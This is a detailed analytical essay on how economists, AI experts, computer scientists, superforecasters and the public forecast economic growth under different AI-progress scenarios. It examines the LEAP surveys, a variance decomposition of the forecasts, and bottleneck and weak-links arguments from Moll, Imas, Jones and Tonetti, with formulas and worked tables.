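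Computer scientists gave the highest growth forecasts for 2030. This partly reflects general optimism, since their unconditional median was 3.0 percent and every other LEAP group's was 2.5. But assuming rapid progress raised their forecast by another 2 points, four times as much as it raised the economists'. Yet their median probability for rapid progress was 15 percent, below the LEAP economists' 20. This is hard to explain if doubt that rapid progress will happen is what holds growth forecasts down.

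Some of the computer scientists' 2030 forecasts are hard to take literally. If growth stays at 2.4 percent through 2027, an average of 5.0 percent over 2025–2029 requires growth of about 9 percent a year in 2028 and 2029. An average of 9.3 percent, where the top quarter begins, requires about 20 percent:

1.093⁵ ≈ 1.024³ × 1.205²

A few respondents may really expect this. Others probably answered for the single year 2030 or didn't work out what the average implied. The 2050 forecasts are a better guide to what computer scientists think advanced AI would do. In those forecasts, the computer scientists' median is slightly below the AI experts'.

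### Where the groups part ways

LEAP's median forecasts for 2050 under all three scenarios show where the disagreement begins.

| Group in LEAP | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Computer scientists | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Public | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Economists, AI experts and computer scientists give almost the same forecasts when they assume AI remains an assistant or a collaborator. They diverge when they assume it surpasses people at most tasks. For AI experts, the step up to moderate progress adds 1.0 point and the step from moderate to rapid adds 2.5, which is roughly the pattern that feedback in the most optimistic growth models would produce. For economists, the second step adds less than the first, 0.6 points compared with 0.9.

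The pattern among AI experts is less certain because in the first survey their medians rose in two nearly equal steps, from 2.6 to 4.0 to 5.3 percent, and they already expected much more growth than economists under moderate progress. But in both surveys, AI experts expected considerably more growth than economists under the same rapid scenario.

However, people who work closely with AI may not expect larger economic effects of every kind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength. Unemployment is a different question from growth, and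 the survey did not give respondents a fixed scenario for AI progress. Still, the similar link is a reason to doubt that AI company staff simply exaggerate every economic effect.

### Later waves of LEAP

LEAP asked about growth again in its tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, this time for advanced and developing economies instead of the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of 5 percent growth for advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10 percent.

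These figures combine economists with AI experts and computer scientists. In February the same mix of experts had also given a median forecast of 5.0 percent, and a 90th percentile forecast of 8.6 percent, for the United States alone. The comparison is rough because the regions differ, but it gives no sign that the typical forecast rose during the spring. Economists made up only 23 percent of LEAP's experts in February, compared with 57 percent in the first survey, so LEAP's headline figures will usually be higher than an economists' median.

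For developing economies, the median expert expected growth close to 6 percent in 2050 even with rapid progress, about the same as in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, blocking the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity to high-productivity jobs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the one-in-ten forecast was at least 11 percent.

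Meanwhile, experts had come to expect AI to have a larger overall impact. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their ratings with those the same people gave nine months earlier. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but hardly at all among the public. The ratings reflect both how capable people expect AI to become and how they think it will affect society, so the rise does not necessarily mean that they expect more growth from a given level of capability.

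### What all the groups had in common

Agreement between these groups is less persuasive because they answered closely related questionnaires from the same institute, with the same three scenarios. A flaw in the questions could push every group's answers in the same direction, and adding 706 members of the public would not remove it.

One candidate is the slow scenario. A commenter on titotal's post argues that it is already very ambitious, since it has household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, and that offering it as the lowest option may distort people's answers. The commenter was concerned with the scenario probabilities, but growth forecasts could be distorted too. A respondent who reads "slow" as "business as usual" may give that scenario the recent growth rate and then add a little for each faster scenario. In LEAP, every group's median for 2030 under slow progress was between 2.3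 and 2.5 percent, close to the recent average of 2.39. Respondents may have answered this way, or they may sincerely believe that AI assistants would leave growth about where it is.

The groups also differed in how much they knew about economic growth. Most members of the public have never had a reason to think about what determines a country's growth rate, and a programmer at an AI company may not have either. When their forecasts are close to the economists', they may have reasoned their way there, or they may have started from the historical figures because they had no better starting point. So their agreement with economists is weaker evidence for bottlenecks than agreement from a second panel of growth specialists would be.

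The samples also have weaknesses. For the first survey, the institute sent roughly 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, and 30 people completed it. Of the 54 superforecasters it invited, 38 completed it. Karger and colleagues weighted only the economists' answers, and they caution that the other groups' results describe the participants, not AI experts or Americans in general. They also excluded about a quarter of the public's growth forecasts after consistency checks, while LEAP's figures include all 706 members of its public panel.

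If there is a shared bias, it did not lead everyone to the same answer. In the first survey, the middle half of AI experts' growth forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress ran from 3.1 to 10.0 percent, or from slightly above normal to four times normal. That range is far wider than the gap between the highest and lowest group medians, which was less than 2 points.

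## Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Growth forecasts can differ because forecasters expect different things from AI or because they disagree about how the economy would respond to it. The economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), ranging from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to total growth of 30 percent. In an October 2025 passage quoted by Karger and colleagues, Cunningham argued that such gaps come mainly from different expectations about how fast AI's capabilities will improve. Cunningham gave less weight to three economic questions: how much AI affects the economy now, how quickly it will spread, and how well AI-produced services can replace human ones.

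Karger and colleagues designed their survey partly to test Cunningham's claim, and they reached the opposite conclusion. If Cunningham is right, people who assume the same AI progress should give similar growth forecasts, but the AI experts' forecasts varied widely even when they all assumed rapid progress.

### The published forecasts

The table shows seven of the fourteen estimates. They come from Daron Acemoglu; the Penn Wharton Budget Model; Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; Goldman Sachs; Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; a later paper by Korinek and Suh; and the research organization Epoch AI. The last two figures are total growth rates, while the others are additions to productivity growth.

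| Forecast | What AI is assumed to do | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | Affect about 10 percent of GDP, perhaps 15 percent within two decades | +0.15 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Make tasks worth 30 percent of GDP cheaper | +0.68 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Replace up to a quarter of current work, without robots | +1.5 points |
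| Baily and colleagues | Make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speed up innovation | +2.8 points |
| Korinek and Suh | Automate all work within twenty years | 18 percent |
| Epoch AI | Automate most work within two decades | 30 percent |

This looks like good support for Cunningham, because growth rises with the amount of work AI can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts with this difference between Acemoglu and Korinek, but it uses two further questions to explain the gap.

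However, several of the forecasters could hardly have disagreed about economics, because they used the same formula and could differ only in the numbers they put into it. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank use Acemoglu's formula in their forecasts for Europe, and Aghion and Bunel use it for their estimate of 0.68 points.

Forecasts that use different models disagree about economics too. Epoch AI's model produces growth of 12 percent a year when AI has automated only 40 percent of tasks. Aghion and Bunel use a share that is not much lower, 30 percent, but get less than one percentage point of extra growth. In their calculation, the gain ends once AI has made those tasks cheaper. In Epoch AI's model, investors keep putting the proceeds into more computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output again. Part of the gap comes from assumptions about how good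 the AI is, but much of it comes from assumptions about how investment responds.

The 30 percent figure is also not quite a forecast. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's paper, doesn't personally expect the US economy to grow that fast over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues test the claim by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts into parts. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is convenient because the contributions from different sources can add up to the total.

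They begin with the distributions fitted to each economist's three percentile forecasts, which for growth are normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Each economist gets one curve for the unconditional forecast and another for rapid progress. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, for which there are only medians, into one and works out its curve from the other answers. If p is the economist's probability of rapid progress,

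unconditional mean = p × rapid mean + (1 − p) × slow/moderate mean

unconditional variance = p × rapid variance + (1 − p) × slow/moderate variance + p(1 − p) × (rapid mean − slow/moderate mean)²

The economist's answers supply everything except the slow/moderate mean and variance, so the two equations determine them.

Pooling the curves gives the distribution of a growth rate drawn at random in three stages: a scenario, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. Within each scenario, economists who consider it more likely get more weight.

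With Y for growth, R for the scenario, I for the economist and E for an average, the total variance is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The bar means "given", so Var(Y | R, I) is the uncertainty that remains for one economist within one scenario.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A sees a 40 percent chance of rapid progress and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. Forecaster B sees a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Both are fairly sure of these rates, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 without it.

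A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast counts four times as much in the pooled mean for that scenario, which is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. The pooled mean for the slow/moderate scenario is about 2.2 percent. The table compares the example with the economists' actual forecasts for 2030. It lists the four parts in the same order as the formula, each as a percentage of total variance.

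| Source of variance | Two-forecaster example | Economists, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8 | 78.7 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78 | 4.9 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11 | 0.3 |

In the example, 89 percent of the variance lies between scenarios. For the economists, only 5.1 percent lies between scenarios and 94.9 percent lies within them. To compare the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues set aside each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounts for 16.1 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about AI progress itself accounts for 0.3 percent.

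The two figures are 19.4 and 0.3 percent for growth in 2050, and 39.7 and 0.2 percent for labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement about the scenarios accounts for at most 0.8 percent of the variance for any group or outcome.

Nearly all of the 5.1 percent between-scenario share comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance contributes to it even if every colleague gives the same probability. Marginal Revolution quotes a thread in which the survey's team mistakenly attributes the whole share, rounded there to 5.2 percent, to disagreement about AI capabilities.

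Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for by far the largest part of the variation in the forecasts. The standard deviation of 2030 growth is 1.49 percentage points. It would fall by only 9 percent, to 1.36 points, if economists knew that rapid AI progress won't happen, and would rise to 1.98 points if they knew that it will.

### Why so little of the variance lies between scenarios

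With two scenarios, the between-scenario variance has a simple form:

between-scenario variance = p(1 − p) × (gap between the scenario means)²

Here p is the average probability of rapid progress, about 0.14. The economists' total variance is 1.494² ≈ 2.23, and the gap between their scenario means is close to one percentage point. The share is therefore

0.14 × 0.86 × 1² / 2.23 ≈ 5 percent

So the result follows almost entirely from how little economists' forecasts change when they assume rapid AI progress, and that small change is what needs explaining.

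Disagreement about the scenarios equals the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the same gap. The published shares imply that these probabilities have a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points, which is large relative to their average of 14 percent. But if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, an 8-point difference in probability changes a growth forecast by less than a tenth of a point.

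The next table shows how the shares of the total variance would change if the gap were larger but the economists' probabilities and the spread of their forecasts within each scenario stayed the same. The shares are approximate percentages.

| Gap between scenario means | Between scenarios, total | Disagreement about which scenario | Disagreement within scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 0.3 | 16 |
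| 3 points | 34 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 points | 67 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 points | 82 | 5 | 3 |

If the gap were more than about seven points, the same economists with the same doubts about AI would appear to disagree mainly about AI. A larger gap would probably also widen the spread of forecasts under rapid progress, so it might have to exceed seven points by some margin before this happened. The low share doesn't explain why the gap is small. Economists would produce a gap of one point if they believed in bottlenecks, if they quietly weakened the scenario, or if they started from the historical growth rate and adjusted it slightly.

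The survey may also have reduced the disagreement about AI by showing respondents earlier survey results, since some may have moved their probabilities towards those results.

The survey paper makes a simpler comparison that does not use the fitted curves. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6 percent for 2030, compared with 2.2 percent for the rest. The middle half of forecasts was almost the same in both groups, at 2.0 to 3.0 percent in the first and 2.0 to 2.9 percent in the second. This supports Karger and colleagues on the narrower point that, among these economists, expectations about AI only weakly predict growth forecasts.

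That doesn't refute Cunningham, who compared forecasts that differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of the surveyed economists expect modest effects, and few hold views like those at the top of that range, so their forecasts can't show why Korinek and Suh's scenario reaches 18 percent.

### Disagreement within each scenario

The abstract of the survey paper attributes most expert disagreement to different beliefs about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems", but the detailed results don't quite support this. Of the 16.1 percent that comes from disagreement within scenarios, 10.5 points arise in the slow/moderate scenario and only 5.6 under rapid progress. Most of this disagreement is therefore about growth in worlds where AI remains an assistant or a collaborator. Some of it may have little to do with AI, since economists also disagree about immigration, trade and the effects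 of an aging population.

The main reason is that each scenario is weighted by its probability, and rapid progress has a low probability. After correcting for this, the economists disagree more about growth under rapid progress than under slow or moderate progress. The standard deviation of their expected growth rates is close to one percentage point in the rapid scenario and about half a point in the slow/moderate one. Disagreement makes up a quarter of the variance within the rapid scenario and about a seventh within the slow/moderate one.

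The forecasts of LEAP's economists and AI experts diverge only under rapid progress, which is better evidence that people disagree about the effects of very capable AI. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is can't directly explain this gap, because both groups were told to assume rapid progress. However, they may have interpreted the scenario's description differently.

### Merged scenarios, capped growth rates and discarded answers

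Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation can count a disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines cognitive abilities with robotics, so two economists can accept the same scenario but imagine different machines. One may also picture progress that barely qualifies as rapid, while the other pictures progress far beyond that. Karger and colleagues think the effect is limited because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in similar ways.

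Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has the same effect. The economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of their probabilities running from 17 to 60 percent, but this counts as disagreement about AI only if it changes the probability of rapid progress. The effect is probably small for 2030. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so a rough calculation suggests that separating them would move about 1 percent of the total variance from economics to AI. That would make the 0.3 percent figure several times larger, but still far below the other figure.

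The cap on extreme growth rates could matter more. The calculation treats any forecast above 10 percent as 10 percent so that a few outliers don't dominate the variance. This is a reasonable precaution with a small sample, but it removes much of the difference between a strong boom and explosive growth.

The middle half of the AI experts' 2050 forecasts under rapid progress covers about seven points, compared with 1.5 points for the economists. Yet the experts' pooled distribution has a smaller standard deviation, 2.48 points compared with 2.74. The cap probably explains this, because many of the experts' forecasts lie at or near it and can't spread any further.

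The calculation also excludes some economists. When an economist's answers imply a negative variance for the merged scenario, which is impossible, Karger and colleagues discard them as incoherent. According to their appendix, this removes 7.0 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 15.6 percent for 2050. The appendix gives a range of 5.7 to 15.6 percent across all outcomes, but the main text gives 11 to 21 percent. Among AI experts, 22 percent of the growth forecasts for 2030 were discarded.

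Some of the discarded answers may have been perfectly consistent. Suppose an economist sees an 8 percent chance of rapid progress and expects growth of about 10 percent if it happens. Otherwise she expects 2.4 percent, with a standard deviation of one point. Her 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts should then be about 1.2, 2.5 and 4.4 percent, because explosive growth is too unlikely to affect the 90th percentile much. A normal curve fitted to these three numbers has a variance of about 1.6. But the gap between her scenarios alone contributes

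0.08 × 0.92 × 7.6² ≈ 4.3

to the variance of her actual beliefs. The equations can balance only if the slow/moderate variance is negative, so the method would exclude her.

Karger and colleagues note that such failures can result from a poorly fitting curve as well as from inconsistent beliefs. The failures are most likely among people who expect rapid progress to change growth dramatically, so removing the affected forecasts tends to shrink the average gap. Because only 7 percent of the economists' 2030 forecasts are affected, removing them is unlikely to shrink a gap from six points to one, but it could hide part of a minority view.

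The decomposition has a further problem for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. The blogger Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, discusses this in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In LEAP, the blogger gave moderate and rapid progress almost equal odds and forecast growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. The forecast differed little between those two scenarios because the blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s in either case. The decomposition would treat nearly all of the blogger's disagreement with other respondents as economic, even though much of it is about what AI will be able to do after 2030.

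The blogger Bayesian Investor finds it plausible that the disagreement over 2030 is mostly about how fast AI will spread, as the survey paper concludes. But the blogger doubts that capability and diffusion are separate questions over longer periods. AI that can start and run companies wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to adopt it, because the new companies could displace them. Economists who expect adoption to take decades may therefore be making an assumption about AI's capabilities as well as about firms.

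## Bottlenecks: the economists' written reasons and the Moll–Imas argument

An economist can accept that AI will surpass people at most tasks and still expect modest growth if they think something other than intelligence limits output. Respondents to the 2025–26 survey explained their forecasts in writing, and these explanations are the most direct evidence of whether they reasoned this way.

### What the economists wrote

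Karger and colleagues grouped the explanations by theme and described the most common themes for each outcome. For GDP, these were productivity gains from AI, past growth rates, slow adoption and reorganization, economic and political headwinds, extreme outcomes under rapid progress, and limits on the labor force such as aging. The summaries give no counts, so half of the economists may have raised a common theme, or only a fifth. Frequency also doesn't measure importance, since an economist may mention regulation in passing and base the forecast on something else.

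Many respondents wrote that AI, and robots in particular, would spread too slowly to raise growth much by 2030, but that wide adoption would raise it later. One economist expected little change by 2030 because companies first have to build power plants and robots, and regulation would slow them down. Another described how a firm that switches to AI spends money on retraining staff and redesigning its processes, which the national accounts don't count as investment. Productivity looks weak while the firm reorganizes and jumps once the new processes raise output, a pattern economists call the J-curve.

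But neither comment explains a forecast made under rapid progress. The economist who mentioned power plants was explaining an unconditional forecast, and the one who described reorganization was explaining growth under slow progress. Karger and colleagues' main findings likewise list adoption lags, aging, policy responses and infrastructure bottlenecks as reasons the unconditional forecasts stay close to past trends. According to the TFP summary, however, economists did cite slow adoption and the J-curve to explain why gains might be small at first and clearer by 2050, even in the moderate and rapid scenarios. It is unclear from the summaries whether respondents also had aging, regulation and infrastructure in mind for the rapid scenario.

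Two of the quoted economists do discuss faster progress, but neither names a bottleneck. One expected AI to have a moderate effect on productivity in every scenario, but said faster scientific discovery would be "a game changer." The other feared that people might lose control of AI or use it to make biological weapons, which could reduce growth to zero. Fear of catastrophe probably doesn't lower the typical forecast, though. The economists' median 10th percentile growth forecast for 2050 is 1.0 percent under rapid progress and 0.4 percent in the unconditional case, so the typical economist expects higher growth in a bad outcome if progress is rapid.

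The forecasts only partly match the economists' written reasons. As with GDP, assuming rapid progress raises forecast TFP growth only slightly more for 2050 (1.0 percentage points) than for 2030 (0.8), which is surprising if diffusion is slow. A few respondents expected a short boom like that of the late 1990s, followed by a return to normal. The median forecast doesn't fit that view, because TFP growth under rapid progress rises from 2.0 percent in 2030 to 2.5 percent in 2050.

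The economists' argument about capital fits their forecasts even less well. Many wrote that AI needs so many data centers, power plants and chips that much of the productivity gain would come from having more capital, which TFP leaves out. One expected TFP to account for a smaller share of productivity growth than in the past, but the median forecasts imply a larger share. TFP growth was half of labor productivity growth in the survey's baseline, and it is over 60 percent under rapid progress (2.5 out of 4.0 percent for 2050). Medians of separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but here they differ from the written argument in direction. Some respondents may have chosen a number first and found reasons for it afterwards.

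Some evidence also supports the bottleneck explanation. Respondents with lower unconditional forecasts were more likely to cite economic and political headwinds, as we would expect if these constraints shaped their answers. In their comments on TFP, AI company employees and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

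In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas give a fuller version of the bottleneck argument. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and cite as evidence OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

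Moll and Imas reach a moderate growth rate without doubting the premise, so a moderate forecast in the survey need not mean that the economist doubted it. Their baseline is also higher than most of the surveyed economists' forecasts. Only about a quarter expected growth of 4.5 percent or more in either period under rapid progress. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Moll and Imas mostly discuss the 2030s, which the survey didn't cover.

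They start by suggesting that forecasters ask how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then work out the yearly rate. To become twice as rich in that time, a country has to grow by 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. If growth takes time to pick up, it has to be faster in the later years. After five years at 2 percent, for example, the economy would have to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within the fifteen years.

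Moll and Imas bet that most people would forecast much lower growth if they thought about levels first. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people answer questions, not about how fast the economy would grow. A tenfold increase in fifteen years sounds absurd because no rich country has experienced one, but no country has had machines that can do most human work either.

Next, they concede that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an explosion. They use a version of the Solow model, the textbook model in which an economy grows by investing part of its output in capital. With K for capital, L for labor and T for technology,

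Y = T × K^α × L^(1−α)

If α is 0.4 and labor stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 32 percent, because each worker has more machines than before but no more time to use them. Automation raises α. If machines could do everything, α would be 1, and doubling the capital would double output. The economy would then grow at the rate

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

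Full automation makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that machines do all the work and that depreciation is 5 percent a year. An economy that invests 30 percent of its output, and produces $0.60 a year for each dollar of capital, grows by 13 percent a year. If it instead invests 20 percent and produces $0.35, it grows by 2 percent.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

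1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology advance explosively.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold with a probability of only 17 percent if they were independent, but they aren't. AI that can automate research can probably also work out how to automate messy jobs, so if one assumption holds, the others become more likely. The fifth may not be necessary, since the economy in the example above grows by 13 percent with no technological progress.

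Income that workers lose to machines goes to the owners of capital, and total demand falls only if the owners neither spend nor invest it. The popular worry that people who lose their jobs can't buy what the machines produce is therefore easy to overstate. Imas, who discusses this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind Cunningham's collection of forecasts. The surveyed economists don't seem to expect one. Their median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress still have workers receiving 45 percent of output and unemployment at 6 percent.

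Research is a more serious uncertainty. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank the Economic Innovation Group, discusses why decades of rising research spending haven't led to booming growth. It cites work by the economist Teresa Fort and coauthors, who find that firms turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to, but that other trends, common to all firms, have pulled growth down. If those trends continue, millions of AI researchers could produce many more ideas and growth would still rise by less than the number of ideas suggests. However, past increases in research were small compared with the one in the rapid scenario, so they are a weak guide to whether such trends could offset an increase that large.

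Moll and Imas end by asking why people in the AI industry expect so much growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has mentioned 10 to 15 percent a year, and others have predicted that the economy will double annually. Moll and Imas mainly explain these forecasts by saying that people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, where AI is changing everything, to the rest of the economy. This could explain an error but can't show that there is one. The same reasoning also applies to economists, who work with long data series in which growth hardly changes.

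Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Growth is measured from that peak so that recovering from a recession does not count as a boom.

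At odds of four to one, the bet is worth taking for Moll if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent. Accepting it is therefore a much weaker commitment than claiming that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, that would contradict the essay, but Moll would still win the bet. The odds probably understate the other side's confidence slightly, because they would collect their winnings in a world where most people are richer and an extra dollar matters less.

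### How weak links limit growth

The second assumption depends on what people do when something becomes very cheap. If they buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total, automating that product keeps pushing up GDP. If they buy only a little more, they spend the money they save on things that machines can't yet make, and those things determine how fast the economy grows. Economists call them weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when a rubber seal failed, even though the other parts worked.

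The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one thing can take the place of another. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the price of A relative to B leads people to use only about 5 percent more A relative to B. For two groups of tasks with equal weight and outputs A and B, total output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Both groups start at 1, so Y is also 1. Suppose AI takes over the first group and A rises without limit while B stays at 1. The term 0.5/A approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so the economy only doubles. Spread over 20 years, that doubling adds 3.5 percent a year, and over 10 years, 7.2 percent.

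The next table shows how total output depends on σ, with equal weights and B fixed at 1. The formula takes a different form for each value of σ.

| Output of the automated tasks (A) | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 | Total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When A only doubles, the elasticity hardly matters. When A rises a hundredfold over 20 years, growth is 3.5 percent a year if σ = 0.5 and almost 19 percent if σ = 2. Growth differs this much because the elasticity determines how the automated tasks' share of spending changes. With σ at 0.5, that share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, so further improvements in those tasks barely affect GDP. With σ at 2, it rises to 91 percent.

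Computing is the best real example. Jones notes that the computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Computing power improved by more than 40 percent a year for half a century, while the US economy kept growing at about its usual rate. But computers took over only a narrow set of tasks, and the rapid scenario is about machines that can do most tasks.

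### What Jones and Tonetti found

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, measured how much automation has contributed to past growth and used the results to simulate the future. According to the March 2026 version of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labor within individual tasks. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If that difference persisted, moving tasks worth 10 percent of all costs from people to machines would initially add about 0.3 points to yearly growth.

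The estimates are preliminary. An earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2026, put the difference at 5 points or more, although it compared capital with a slightly broader measure. That month the pair also gave a talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), at Markus' Academy, an online seminar at Princeton. A summary of the talk attributes around half of past growth to automation.

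The model assumes that σ is below 1, so tasks are weak links for one another, and that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs. Jones and Tonetti explain in their slides that this second assumption is equivalent to people being relatively unproductive at those tasks. They connect it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Each newly automated task then brings a large gain, but the tasks hardest for machines stay with people longest.

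The same logic applies to research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers do enormous calculations instantly, but people still decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late. The risks may come early, because damage to one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before it speeds up economic growth. This possibility is relevant to Moll and Imas's assumption about cyber incidents.

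Near-complete automation doesn't have to make growth explode either. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents an earlier model and describes conditions under which growth stays steady while machines take over nearly everything. The mechanism comes from William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth absorb a rising share of spending. As machines get better at their tasks, those tasks make up a shrinking share of the economy.

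Bottlenecks need not keep growth at 2 percent forever. In the journal version of Jones's article, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. That is higher than the surveyed economists' median for 2050, even though Jones argues that bottlenecks are important. Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on June 30, 2026, but the company made contact only after the article was finished.

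### Replies to the weak-links argument

Critics had answered much of this before Moll and Imas published their essay. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the Jones–Tonetti model's forecasts that AI would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Coey objects that the model leaves out innovation aimed at bottlenecks. In practice, the scarcest thing is usually the most profitable to improve, so inventors and their AI systems would work on it.

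This objection matters because, in the formula above, total output is 2 × B once A is abundant, so the economy grows exactly as fast as B. If AI can raise B by 10 percent a year, the economy also grows by 10 percent a year, so the weak link limits growth only while it improves slowly.

The model's results also depend heavily on its inputs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that in the model's fastest scenario, in which every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth rises to 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. The blogger also thinks that energy will be the main weak link after 2030 and that human labor will matter much less. An economist can therefore believe in weak links and still expect fast growth. The two sides disagree about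 how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* attributes explosive growth to investors being able to add AI workers much faster than the human population grows. The model's developers were surprised that partial automation was enough to produce explosive growth.

A simple change to the two-group example makes this less surprising. So far, B has stayed at 1, as if everyone who lost a job to AI went home. If those workers move to the remaining tasks instead, B doubles, and total output rises to 4 instead of 2. In general, if machines take over a share s of all tasks and their output is unlimited, total output is multiplied by

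1 / (1 − s) if the displaced workers stop working

1 / (1 − s)² if they all move to the remaining tasks

The table spreads these gains over fifteen years, with σ at 0.5 and no other source of growth.

| Share of tasks that machines take over | Yearly growth if displaced workers stop working | Yearly growth if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.9 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.7 percent | 9.7 percent |
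| 80 percent | 11.3 percent | 23.9 percent |
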